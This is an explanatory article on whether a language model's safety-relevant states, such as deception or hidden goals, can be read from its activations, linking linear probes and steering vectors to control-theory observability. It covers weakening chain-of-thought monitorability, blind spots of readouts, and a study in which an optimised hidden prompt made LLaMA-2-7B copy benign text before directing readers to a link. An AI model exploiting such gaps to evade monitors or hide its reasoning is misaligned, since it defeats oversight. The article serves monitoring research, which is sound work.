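# Whether a language model's safety-relevant state can be observed from its activations

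## Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. It chooses each piece by doing many calculations on the text so far, and the intermediate numbers are its *activations*. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. Safety researchers study activations because some properties of a model's ongoing computation bear on harm. For example, the model may represent its own statement as false, pursue a hidden goal, or have settled on a damaging action. Such a property is a *safety-relevant state*, and a *readout* is any function that estimates one from activations. With good readouts, a developer could detect these states and perhaps change the activations while the model is still answering, which is called *runtime steering*. Control theory, the mathematics used to design autopilots and thermostats,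 has exact terms for these two abilities. Roughly, a system is observable if measurements determine its hidden state, and controllable if inputs can move that state to any chosen value.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is easier to read than activations. But models need to write less of their reasoning than they used to, and the unwritten part still takes place in their activations. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that take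 strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used a wider mix of tasks, put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is right, the trend occurs because the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can work out without writing steps down.

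### How a transformer computes the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table that covers the whole vocabulary. Each position in the text now has its own vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something and adds the result to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the *residual stream*. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

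*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore yields about 131 million residual-stream numbers, counting one vector per position after each layer.

Each layer has two steps. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with $h_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$:

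$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(h_1^{l-1}, \dots, h_i^{l-1})$$

$$h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}(m_i^{l})$$

The first step, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. A layer has several *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at the current position by one learned matrix to get a *query*, and the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by another to get *keys*. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score for that key's position, and the head turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the *values*, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the current position's stream. If the current token is "it" and a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the earlier token "dog", most of what the head adds comes from the "dog" position.

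The second step, the feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each step, which the equations leave out.)

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a new token never alters the vectors at earlier positions. The software can therefore store every position's keys and values in a *key-value cache* and compute only the new token's vectors at each step, which makes generation practical. Information the model computed at the third token is still available at the five-thousandth, provided that it was encoded in the stored keys and values and that some attention head puts weight on the third position. Researchers often take readings at the last position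 because only there can the model draw on the entire text.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an *unembedding* matrix. This produces one number, a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure.

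Elhage and colleagues describe three features of this design that matter for reading the residual stream. The first is that layers take in the stream through linear maps, which compute weighted sums of its entries, although the rescaling complicates this a little. Later layers can therefore directly use any information that a weighted sum can extract, which is some reason to start with weighted sums when looking for it.

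The individual entries of an activation vector have no special meaning. If we rotated the whole space, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. So it makes more sense to look for a *direction*, a fixed weighting of all the entries, than to ask what entry number 1,207 represents.

The last feature, the stream's narrowness, is less encouraging. A feed-forward network typically has four times as many internal units as the stream has entries, so by halfway up a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many units as there are entries could have written to the stream. Many quantities have to share the same space, and Elhage and colleagues expected such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. They also saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote, so a quantity present at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30.

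Looped transformers send the vectors through some of their layers more than once. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one of these models (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*). For a repeated layer, a label such as "layer 20" would also need a pass number.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. For an activation vector $h$,

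$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $w$ has one weight for each entry of $h$ and $b$ is a constant that sets the threshold. A positive score means "property present" and a negative one "absent".

To find $w$ and $b$, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs the model on them, records the activations at some layer and position, and usually fits a logistic regression. This treats $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ as the probability that the property is present, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses this form without the constant $b$. Researchers often fit a separate probe at every layer to see where the property can be read. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in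 Transformer-based language models* (2026) does so after standardizing each entry of $h$ (subtracting its average and dividing by its spread) so that entries with large values do not dominate. Fitting a probe does not change the language model, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, keeps all of the model's weights fixed throughout.

A probe must be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random. A property is therefore called *linearly recoverable* only when a linear probe succeeds on new examples. This test is much easier when the examples are new sentences from the same template than when they come from a new kind of situation.

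There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no fitting at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

The *difference of means* $v$ is the average activation on one class of examples minus the average on the other. The score of a new activation $h$ is $v \cdot h$, and the score of the midpoint between the two averages is a natural threshold.

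A toy example shows why the two methods can disagree. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and a researcher records it after three true statements and three false ones, with "false" as the positive class. Suppose also that a longer statement raises both entries equally, and that falsehood adds 2 to the first entry only.

| Statement | Activation $h$ | Difference-of-means score | Linear probe score |
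|---|---|---|---|
| True, short | (0, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| True, medium | (2, 2) | 4 | −1 |
| True, long | (4, 4) | 8 | −1 |
| False, short | (2, 0) | 4 | +1 |
| False, medium | (4, 2) | 8 | +1 |
| False, long | (6, 4) | 12 | +1 |

The averages are (4, 2) for the false statements and (2, 2) for the true ones, so $v = (2, 0)$. The midpoint is (3, 2), which scores 6. With that threshold, the method gets four of the six right; it takes the long true statement for a false one and the short false statement for a true one, because length shifts the first entry as much as falsehood does. The last column uses $w = (1, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Subtracting the second entry cancels the effect of length, and all six come out right. Logistic regression heads for this direction. (On data that a line can split perfectly, it would go on enlarging the weights for ever to make its probabilities more extreme, so in practice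 software adds a penalty on large weights.)

The second entry is unrelated to falsehood here. The probe gives it a large weight only because it helps remove a nuisance. The weights of a good probe therefore do not show where the model stores the property.

### Measuring how well a readout works

Plain accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. If 1 response in 100 is deceptive, a readout that labels every response "honest" is 99 per cent accurate. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives, so that readout scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The difference-of-means scores in the table classify two of three positives and two of three negatives correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67.

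That number depends on the threshold, unlike *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the readout scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has nine pairs of one false and one true statement. The difference-of-means score ranks six of them correctly, ties on two and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. The probe's AUROC is 1.

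AUROC can make a readout look better than it is. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of text, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but the old threshold may now flag everything. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. People running a live system can tolerate only so many false alarms, so a more practical measure is the *true-positive rate*, the share of harmful cases that the readout catches, at a fixed *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the toy example, a researcher who tolerated no false alarms would have to set the difference-of-means threshold above 8, and would then catch one false statement in three.

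The fixed false-positive rate often has to be very low. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a readout that catches 90 per cent of them at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Whether published deception probes perform well enough at very low false-positive rates has to be tested empirically, and AUROC alone is not enough to determine it.

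### Steering vectors

A direction can also serve to change the model. A *steering vector* $v$ is a vector that someone adds to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the direction. Researchers usually add the steering vector at one layer, at some or all token positions. Every later layer then computes from the altered activation vector. The change also affects later tokens, because they attend to cached keys and values that those layers computed from altered vectors.

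The vector $v$ is often a difference of means. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes it as the average activation on prompts with the target answer minus the average on prompts with other answers. Steering can also modify the outputs of attention heads instead of adding a vector directly to the residual stream. *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (2025) describes, as background, a method that gives each targeted head its own direction, scales it by $\alpha$, and adds it to that head's output.

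In the toy model, the medium true statement is at (2, 2). Adding the difference of means once moves it to (4, 2), the position of the medium false statement. Adding the probe's weights $w = (1, -1)$ moves it to (3, 1). The probe scores both new points +1, so it classifies both as false. By arithmetic alone, adding $\alpha w$ to any activation raises the probe's score by $\alpha$ times the squared length of $w$, whatever the model does next. But the effect on the model's text depends on how later layers process the new vector, and steering experiments often find that the effect is weak or unwanted.

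## Observability and controllability in control theory

Control theory has an exact condition for inferring a hidden quantity from measurements, called observability, and another for moving it with inputs, called controllability. A system can satisfy either without the other. Rudolf Kalman introduced both conditions in 1960 in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*. They concern a system's *state*, the smallest set of numbers needed now to predict how the system will behave later. The state of a thrown ball is its position and velocity. One photograph shows only its position, but two taken a moment apart also let us calculate its velocity without measuring it directly.

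The easiest systems to analyse are linear and move in discrete steps:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t)$$

Here the state $x(t)$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $u(t)$ holds the inputs that someone can choose, and $y(t)$ holds the measurements. The matrix $A$ determines how the state changes by itself, $B$ determines how the inputs affect the state, and $C$ determines which combinations of the state's numbers the sensors measure. The observer knows all three matrices and the inputs, but not the initial state.

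A system with three components, one sensor and one input is enough to show all the main ideas:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sensor measures the first component. At each step, that component keeps 90 per cent of its value and gains 10 per cent of the second component's value. The second component keeps 80 per cent of its value, and the third keeps 70 per cent of its value and gains the input.

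### Observability

A system is *observable* if any two different initial states, given the same inputs, produce different outputs at some point. A finite record of outputs then fixes the initial state, and the equations give every later one. It makes no difference which inputs were used, because the observer can calculate their contribution to the output and subtract it. With the inputs at zero, the outputs are $y(0) = Cx(0)$, $y(1) = CAx(0)$, $y(2) = CA^2x(0)$ and so on. Stacking the matrices from the first $n$ of these equations gives the *observability matrix*:

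$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

*Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) gives a rank test for observability. The system is observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its rows are linearly independent. If the measurements have no noise, recording for more than $n$ steps adds no information. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, $A^n$ is a weighted sum of lower powers of $A$, so every later output is a weighted sum of the first $n$ outputs.

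For the example,

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.81 & 0.17 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 2, so the system is not observable. The second component can still be recovered, although no sensor measures it, because it affects the first component, which a sensor does measure. Suppose the system starts at (1, 2, 5), so the outputs are 1, 1.1 and 1.15. The first component alone would have produced 0.9 at the second measurement. The extra 0.2 must be a tenth of the second component's initial value, which was therefore 2.

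The third component affects neither the other components nor the output, so starting at (1, 2, −40) gives exactly the same outputs at all times as starting at (1, 2, 5). The states that produce no output, here those of the form $(0, 0, c)$, make up the *unobservable subspace*, which is the null space of $\mathcal{O}$. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* (Rahn, 2001) points out that adding one of these states to any other leaves the output unchanged. A better algorithm or a longer recording can't distinguish the two starting states, because they produce identical data.

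### Controllability

A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can take it from any initial state to any chosen state in finite time. Starting from zero, the state after $n$ steps is

$$x(n) = Bu(n-1) + ABu(n-2) + \dots + A^{n-1}Bu(0)$$

The inputs can therefore produce exactly the weighted sums of the columns of the *controllability matrix* $\mathcal{C} = (B \;\; AB \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B)$, and the system is controllable when this matrix has rank $n$. In the example the columns are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0.7) and (0, 0, 0.49), so the matrix has rank 1. The input can set the third component, which is unobservable, to any value in a single step, but it never affects the other two.

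By 1968 Kalman was using "controllable" more narrowly, for states that inputs can bring to zero, and "reachable" for states that inputs can produce from zero. In a system that resets itself to zero at every step and has no working input, every state is controllable but only zero is reachable. The two properties are equivalent when $A$ is invertible, as it is here.

### Duality

The *dual* of a system has the transpose of $A$ as its state matrix and the transpose of $C$ as its input matrix. Its controllability matrix is the transpose of the original system's observability matrix. Transposing a matrix does not change its rank, so by the two rank tests, a system is observable exactly when its dual is controllable.

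In the example, transposing $A$ reverses the leak, so the first component now feeds the second. An input on the first component of the dual can therefore move the second component too, but not the third. Duality lets engineers turn any theorem or algorithm about placing sensors into one about placing inputs. But it relates two different systems, so it does not establish whether inputs can move what sensors can observe in the same system.

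### What a Gramian adds

The rank of the observability matrix determines whether the state can be recovered, but not how accurately. If the leak from the second component to the first were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the matrix would still have rank 2, but recovering the second component from two measurements would require dividing by 0.001. An error of 0.01 in the second measurement would then become an error of 10 in the recovered component.

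The *observability Gramian* measures how strongly each state shows up in the output. In discrete time it is

$$W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^{\mathsf T})^k C^{\mathsf T} C A^k$$

For an initial state $x$ and no input, $x^{\mathsf T} W_o x$ is the sum of the squares of all the outputs that follow. The example gives

$$W_o \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.26 & 1.69 & 0 \\ 1.69 & 0.90 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

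One unit of the first component alone produces an output energy of 5.26, one unit of the second produces 0.90, and one unit of the third produces zero. With the leak at 0.001, the output energy from the second component falls to 0.00009.

The Gramian also shows how much a long record helps when measurements are noisy. If each measurement has an independent error of the same typical size, the two-measurement formula estimates the second component with an error about 13 times that size. A least-squares fit to the whole record reduces this to about 1.7 times. With the weaker leak, even the whole record leaves an error 168 times the noise. The second component is recoverable in both systems according to the rank test, but in practice an observer with a mediocre sensor could recover it only in the first.

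There is a matching *controllability Gramian*, $W_c = \sum_k A^k B B^{\mathsf T} (A^{\mathsf T})^k$, which gives the cheapest way to reach a state, counting the sum of squared inputs as the cost. In the example its only nonzero entry is 1.96, for the third component. Raising that component from 0 to 1 costs at least 1/1.96, or about 0.51, if the input can spread over many steps, and 1 if it has to happen in one. (Both infinite sums need a system that decays. Otherwise engineers sum over a fixed number of steps.)

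These strengths depend on the units, unlike a rank, which no change of coordinates affects. For example, measuring the second component in thousandths would change its entry in $W_o$. Rahn also warns against ignoring a direction just because it is hard to observe. If small inputs can push the state a long way in that direction, the effect on the output may still be large.

### Functional observability

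Often nobody needs the whole state. Someone who monitors a power grid for attacks, or a language model for deception, wants one or a few quantities. Write such a quantity as $z = Fx$, where $F$ is a row of weights (or several rows, for several quantities). Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, call a system *functionally observable* with respect to $F$ if a finite record of inputs and outputs determines the initial value of $z$, whatever the initial state was. The test is

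$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} \mathcal{O} \\ F \end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}(\mathcal{O})$$

If appending $F$ to the observability matrix does not raise its rank, $F$ is a weighted sum of the matrix's rows. Applying the same weights to the outputs gives $z$.

For the second component, $F = (0, 1, 0)$. This is 10 times the second row of $\mathcal{O}$ minus 9 times the first, so the rank stays at 2. The same combination of outputs gives $x_2(0) = 10y(1) - 9y(0)$, which is 2 for outputs of 1 and 1.1, as before. For the third component, $F = (0, 0, 1)$ raises the rank to 3, so the test fails. It also fails for $F = (0, 1, 1)$, the sum of the second and third components, because the third component could have any value. Ordinary observability is the special case in which $F$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the whole state.

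A quantity that passes this test may still need a large estimator to track it. An estimator that runs alongside the system may have to track other quantities too, and Mohamed Darouach found rank conditions for when it doesn't need them. Montanari, Duan and colleagues illustrate this in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) with a network of ten variables and two sensors. One variable has no path to a sensor, so the observability matrix has rank 9, but they can still estimate their target if they track one auxiliary variable with it. They then add a link that makes the network fully observable. Estimating every unmeasured variable now requires an estimator with eight variables, while the target alone still requires two. If they remove one sensor, the other still determines the target, but the estimator needs seven variables.

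Duality weakens when only part of the state matters. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2025), in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks*, prove that if measurements determine $Fx$ in a system, then inputs to the dual system can set its $Fx$ to any value. The converse can fail, so being able to set a quantity in the dual does not guarantee that it can be estimated in the original system. In the dual of the example, an input can give the sum of the second and third components any value by moving the second alone, but an observer of the original system needs both components to estimate that sum.

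### Detectability

An unobservable component does less harm if it fades. The observer can run a copy of the third component's equation with the known inputs, starting from a guess. Any error in that guess shrinks to 70 per cent of its previous size at each step, so an initial error of 5 falls to 0.14 after ten steps without any measurement to correct it.

Now change the 0.7 in $A$ to 1.1. The outputs stay exactly the same, because the third component never reached them, but the error grows from 5 to 13 in ten steps and to almost 590 in fifty. A system is *detectable* if everything unobservable in it decays by itself, and Chen, in *Controllable and Observable Subspaces*, states this as a condition on eigenvalues: those of the unobservable part must all have absolute value below 1. The original example is detectable, and the version with 1.1 is not. (The word has nothing to do with detecting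 deception.)

The guarantee depends on the observer knowing the inputs. If somebody secretly added 3 to the third component at every step, that component would settle at 10 while the observer's estimate settled at 0, even though the system is still detectable.

The corresponding condition for control, *stabilizability*, requires every part of the state that the inputs cannot affect to decay on its own. The version with 1.1 meets this condition because the input acts directly on the growing component. But the measurements contain no information about which input to apply, so feedback based on estimated states needs both conditions.

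### The four parts of a system

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that one can split every linear system into four parts, according to whether inputs can move them and whether outputs reveal them. In suitable coordinates, with the parts in the order controllable and observable, controllable only, observable only, and neither, the matrices take the form below, where an asterisk marks a block that need not be zero:

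$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \ast & 0 & \ast & 0 \\ \ast & \ast & \ast & \ast \\ 0 & 0 & \ast & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \ast & \ast \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} \ast \\ \ast \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} \ast & 0 & \ast & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the first and third rows of $A$ keep unobservable parts from influencing observable ones. The zeros in the third and fourth rows keep anything the inputs can move from influencing the parts they cannot. The running example fills only two of the four places:

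| | Observable | Not observable |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | (none) | Third component |
| **Not controllable** | First and second components | (none) |

Kalman also proved that experiments which start a system from rest, apply inputs and record outputs can identify only the part that is both controllable and observable. The example has no such part, so an experimenter who started it at zero would record only zeros, whatever the input, and might conclude that there was nothing inside. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, warned engineers about the "hidden instabilities" that such experiments miss. A hidden component that keeps growing may eventually damage the equipment, or become so large that a coupling too weak to include in the linear model starts to matter.

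A system's controllable and uncontrollable parts need not match the components in its description. Gilbert describes two identical subsystems that receive the same input. The input can move either one to any value, but it can't move both independently, because the difference between them decays in the same way whatever the input is. That difference is the uncontrollable part, and checking each subsystem separately would not reveal it.

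### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, $x(t+1) = f(x(t))$ and $y(t) = h(x(t))$, and no single matrix determines observability for all states. The usual test forms a matrix from the derivatives of the successive outputs with respect to each entry of the initial state. If that matrix has rank $n$ throughout some neighbourhood of a state, the outputs distinguish that state from nearby states. For a linear system, the derivatives are the same at every state, and the matrix is $\mathcal{O}$.

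The test is local, and passing it is sufficient but not necessary for distinguishing a state from nearby states. In a simple example, the state is a single number that shrinks by a tenth at each step, and a sensor measures its square. The test succeeds near 3, since 3 and 3.1 give different outputs. But 3 and −3 give identical outputs at every step, so the sign can't be recovered. The test fails at 0 because the slope of the square is zero there, even though 0 can be distinguished from every other state, since only 0 gives an output of zero.

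Observability can also vary with the state a system is in. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems*, by Montanari, Freitas and colleagues, extends functional observability to nonlinear systems and applies it to the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, of which only the first is measured. The first variable's rate of change is a linear function of the first two variables, so its record determines the second everywhere. The third variable affects the other two only through its product with the first. That product vanishes when the first variable is zero, and reconstructions of the full state have large errors when the first variable is close to zero.

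## What counts as the state of a transformer, and who can see it

To apply these definitions to a language model, we have to choose what counts as time, which numbers make up the state, and what the sensors measure. A transformer allows several choices, and whether it is observable depends on which we make.

### Two kinds of time

One choice is to treat depth as time. Each layer is then one step, and a network with $L$ layers is the nonlinear system

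$$h_{\ell+1} = f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad z = g(h_L)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations after layer $\ell$ and $z$ holds the logits. Hamadouche and Hussain (2026), in *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, use this form to estimate how many hidden directions an image classifier needs. Such a system stops after $L$ steps, and its rule changes at every step because each layer has its own weights.

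The alternative is to count each new token as one step. Each step then includes a full pass through the layers, and the run lasts as long as the model keeps writing. A deception that spans a conversation unfolds over these token steps. Counting layers as steps is better for finding the layer at which a model classifies a statement as false.

If each token is a time step, at least four things could serve as the state. The sizes below are for a 1,000-token text in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 residual-stream entries per position.

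| Candidate state | Approximate size | What it fixes, given the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens themselves | 2 KB | Everything that follows, apart from random draws |
| Final-layer vector at the last position | 5 KB | The probabilities of the next token |
| Vectors at all positions after one layer | 5 MB | All later layers' results, and so the next token's probabilities |
| Key-value cache | 136 MB | With the newest token, everything that follows, apart from random draws |

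The vector and cache sizes follow from per-token figures in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The cache is by far the largest, but it holds no information beyond what is in the residual stream, because the model computes every key and value from the residual stream with fixed matrices. In six models, Qasim and colleagues replaced the residual-stream vectors in a run on one text with those from another text. The output probabilities then exactly matched those of the text the vectors came from, whichever layer they used.

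However, one layer's vectors do not directly supply what the model needs to compute the token after next. To process a new token up to layer 20, the model needs the earlier positions' keys and values from all the layers below, and running forwards from layer 20 cannot produce them.

For safety, it is more useful to treat a transformer's activations for the text so far as its state, and whatever a given observer can see as the measurements. Under Kalman's definition of a state, the smallest set of numbers that predicts later behaviour, the tokens would be the better choice, because anyone with the tokens and the weights can recompute everything else. But the text is usually known, and the open question is what the model computes from it.

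Some other architectures leave less room for choice about what counts as the state. Mamba models, for instance, compress the past into an explicit recurrent state, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) applies the classical Gramians to it.

### A reader who sees only text

Someone who uses a model through a website sees its text and nothing else. What such a reader can infer is the subject of *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*. It writes the model as

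$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t), \qquad u(t) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad y(t) = \phi(x(t))$$

Here $x(t)$ is the *token window*, the last $c$ tokens. The network $\phi$ turns the window into an output vector $y(t)$, and $\pi$ uses that vector to pick a new token. The matrix $A$ shifts every token one place and drops the oldest, and $b$ puts the new token in the free place.

Liu and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ and $\pi$ are deterministic, the first $t$ generated tokens determine the last $t$ places of the window, and $c$ generated tokens determine all of it. The proof tracks how each new token shifts the window. Suppose the window holds four tokens and starts as "a b c d". After the model writes "e f g", the window is "d e f g", and the reader knows all of it except "d". One more token pushes "d" out, so the reader then knows the whole window. If the reader knows the prompt, usually because they wrote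 it, they know the window from the start, and the model is observable.

The theorem holds for any deterministic network, including one that computes a lie at every step, so it isn't evidence that a model is honest. It does rule out private memory, because whatever a standard transformer carries from one token to the next is a function of the text. Anyone with the text and the weights can rerun the model and get the same activations. A reader without the weights knows which text produced the activations but little else about them.

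The result does not hold when the system prompt is hidden. Developers often place instructions before the user's text, so the context window contains tokens that the user neither wrote nor sees. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B one of 100 possible hidden tokens, followed by an ordinary sentence as the user's prompt, and let the model generate up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The largest group of hidden tokens that led to identical text contained about 35 per cent of the 100 for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was a vector that matched no token, the figures were about 70 and 15 per cent.

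Optimising the prompt to expose differences shrank the largest group of hidden tokens that a reader couldn't tell apart in GPT-2 to about 1 per cent of 1,000. These models are small and old, and a single hidden token often has little effect on what a model writes, so the percentages probably don't apply to current systems. A reader who saw the output probabilities as well as the chosen tokens could also tell more hidden prompts apart.

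In a more worrying demonstration from the same paper, Liu and colleagues optimised a hidden vector so that LLaMA-2-7B first wrote the same text as it would with a harmless system prompt, and then diverged. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, the model began with the same bland definition in both cases, but with the optimised vector it then told the reader to visit a link. Crafting such a vector took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. Someone reading only the text cannot rely here on the rule that $n$ steps of output are enough for a linear system, because two nonlinear systems can be designed to agree for any number of steps and then diverge.

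Liu and colleagues also consider models that feed a vector back to themselves instead of a token. For some networks and feedback matrices, the outputs determine neither the initial state nor the current one. This existence proof doesn't establish how many such designs are unobservable, but it does show that the guarantee for ordinary transformers depends on their feeding back only tokens.

### How much of a hidden vector reaches the output

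The text reader's difficulty has a counterpart inside the network, where some changes to the activations hardly affect the output. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden vector at some layer, for input $x$. Hamadouche and Hussain average over $N$ inputs to get an observability Gramian for that layer:

$$G_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i)^{\mathsf T} J(x_i)$$

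For a unit vector $v$, $v^{\mathsf T} G_o v$ is the average squared change in the logits from a small push along $v$, divided by the squared size of the push. The input-side counterpart of $G_o$ is the covariance of the hidden vectors, which measures how much they vary across the data in each direction.

They tested a classifier of handwritten digits with four hidden layers of 256 units each. To count the directions that matter, they kept the largest eigenvalues of each matrix until these made up 99.99 per cent of the total. By this count, the activations in the last hidden layer varied along 248 directions, but only 10 of the 256 directions affected the output. This is because the network computes ten logits from this layer by a single linear map, so at least 246 independent directions have no effect on them. A linear probe on the same layer can use every direction in which the activations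 vary.

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the dimension of its residual stream, so the number of logits does not force such blind spots at the last position. But they do exist at earlier positions. The final-layer vector at an earlier position has already been used to predict the next token, and in a standard transformer no later calculation uses it. Changing it would not affect any future text, although a probe could easily read it.

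The Gramian has limits as a safety measure. It averages small, local effects, so a direction that matters only when a rare trigger phrase appears may get a very low score. As defined here, it also covers only the immediate output and misses effects that reach later tokens through the cache. The result also depends on the choice of state. In *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025), Moon stacks the activations of all hidden layers into one state vector and analyses the network around a single input. Only the last hidden layer gets a nonzero observability score, because the earlier layers affect the output through it. If depth were treated as time, those earlier layers could score highly.

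A related method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say. It uses derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier one and averages them over prompts and positions, as *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) explains. In the notation of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), with $J_\ell$ for that average and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix,

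$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The lens averages $J$ rather than $J^{\mathsf T}J$, so opposite effects can cancel. A direction that makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half would appear in the Gramian but might not appear in the lens.

Experiments confirm that a probe can detect information that is missing from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, fitted linear probes to middle layers to predict how badly a model would do on the next token. He uses "observability" to mean the accuracy of such a probe after controlling for the model's confidence, which is narrower than the control-theory meaning. Controlling for confidence, which the output already reveals, removed 60 per cent of an ordinary probe's signal on average across 14 models. The remainder was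 still useful in some models. On question answering, a probe that flagged 20 per cent of the answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a confidence check missed.

### A reader who sees the activations

The developer, or anyone else who runs the model, can record the residual stream directly. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves something close to full observability for them. With probability 1, no two different prompts give the same final-layer vector at the last position, so this single vector determines the whole prompt.

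The proof starts from two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. For a model with weights $\theta$, let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last vector for prompt $s$, and consider the squared distance

$$d(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A transformer combines operations such as multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions, so $d$ is a *real-analytic* function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume, as sine is zero only at isolated points. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case with a single setting of the weights that separates the prompts, in which an attention head copies the first differing token to the last position. If a developer draws the initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, there is therefore zero probability that $d$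 is zero.

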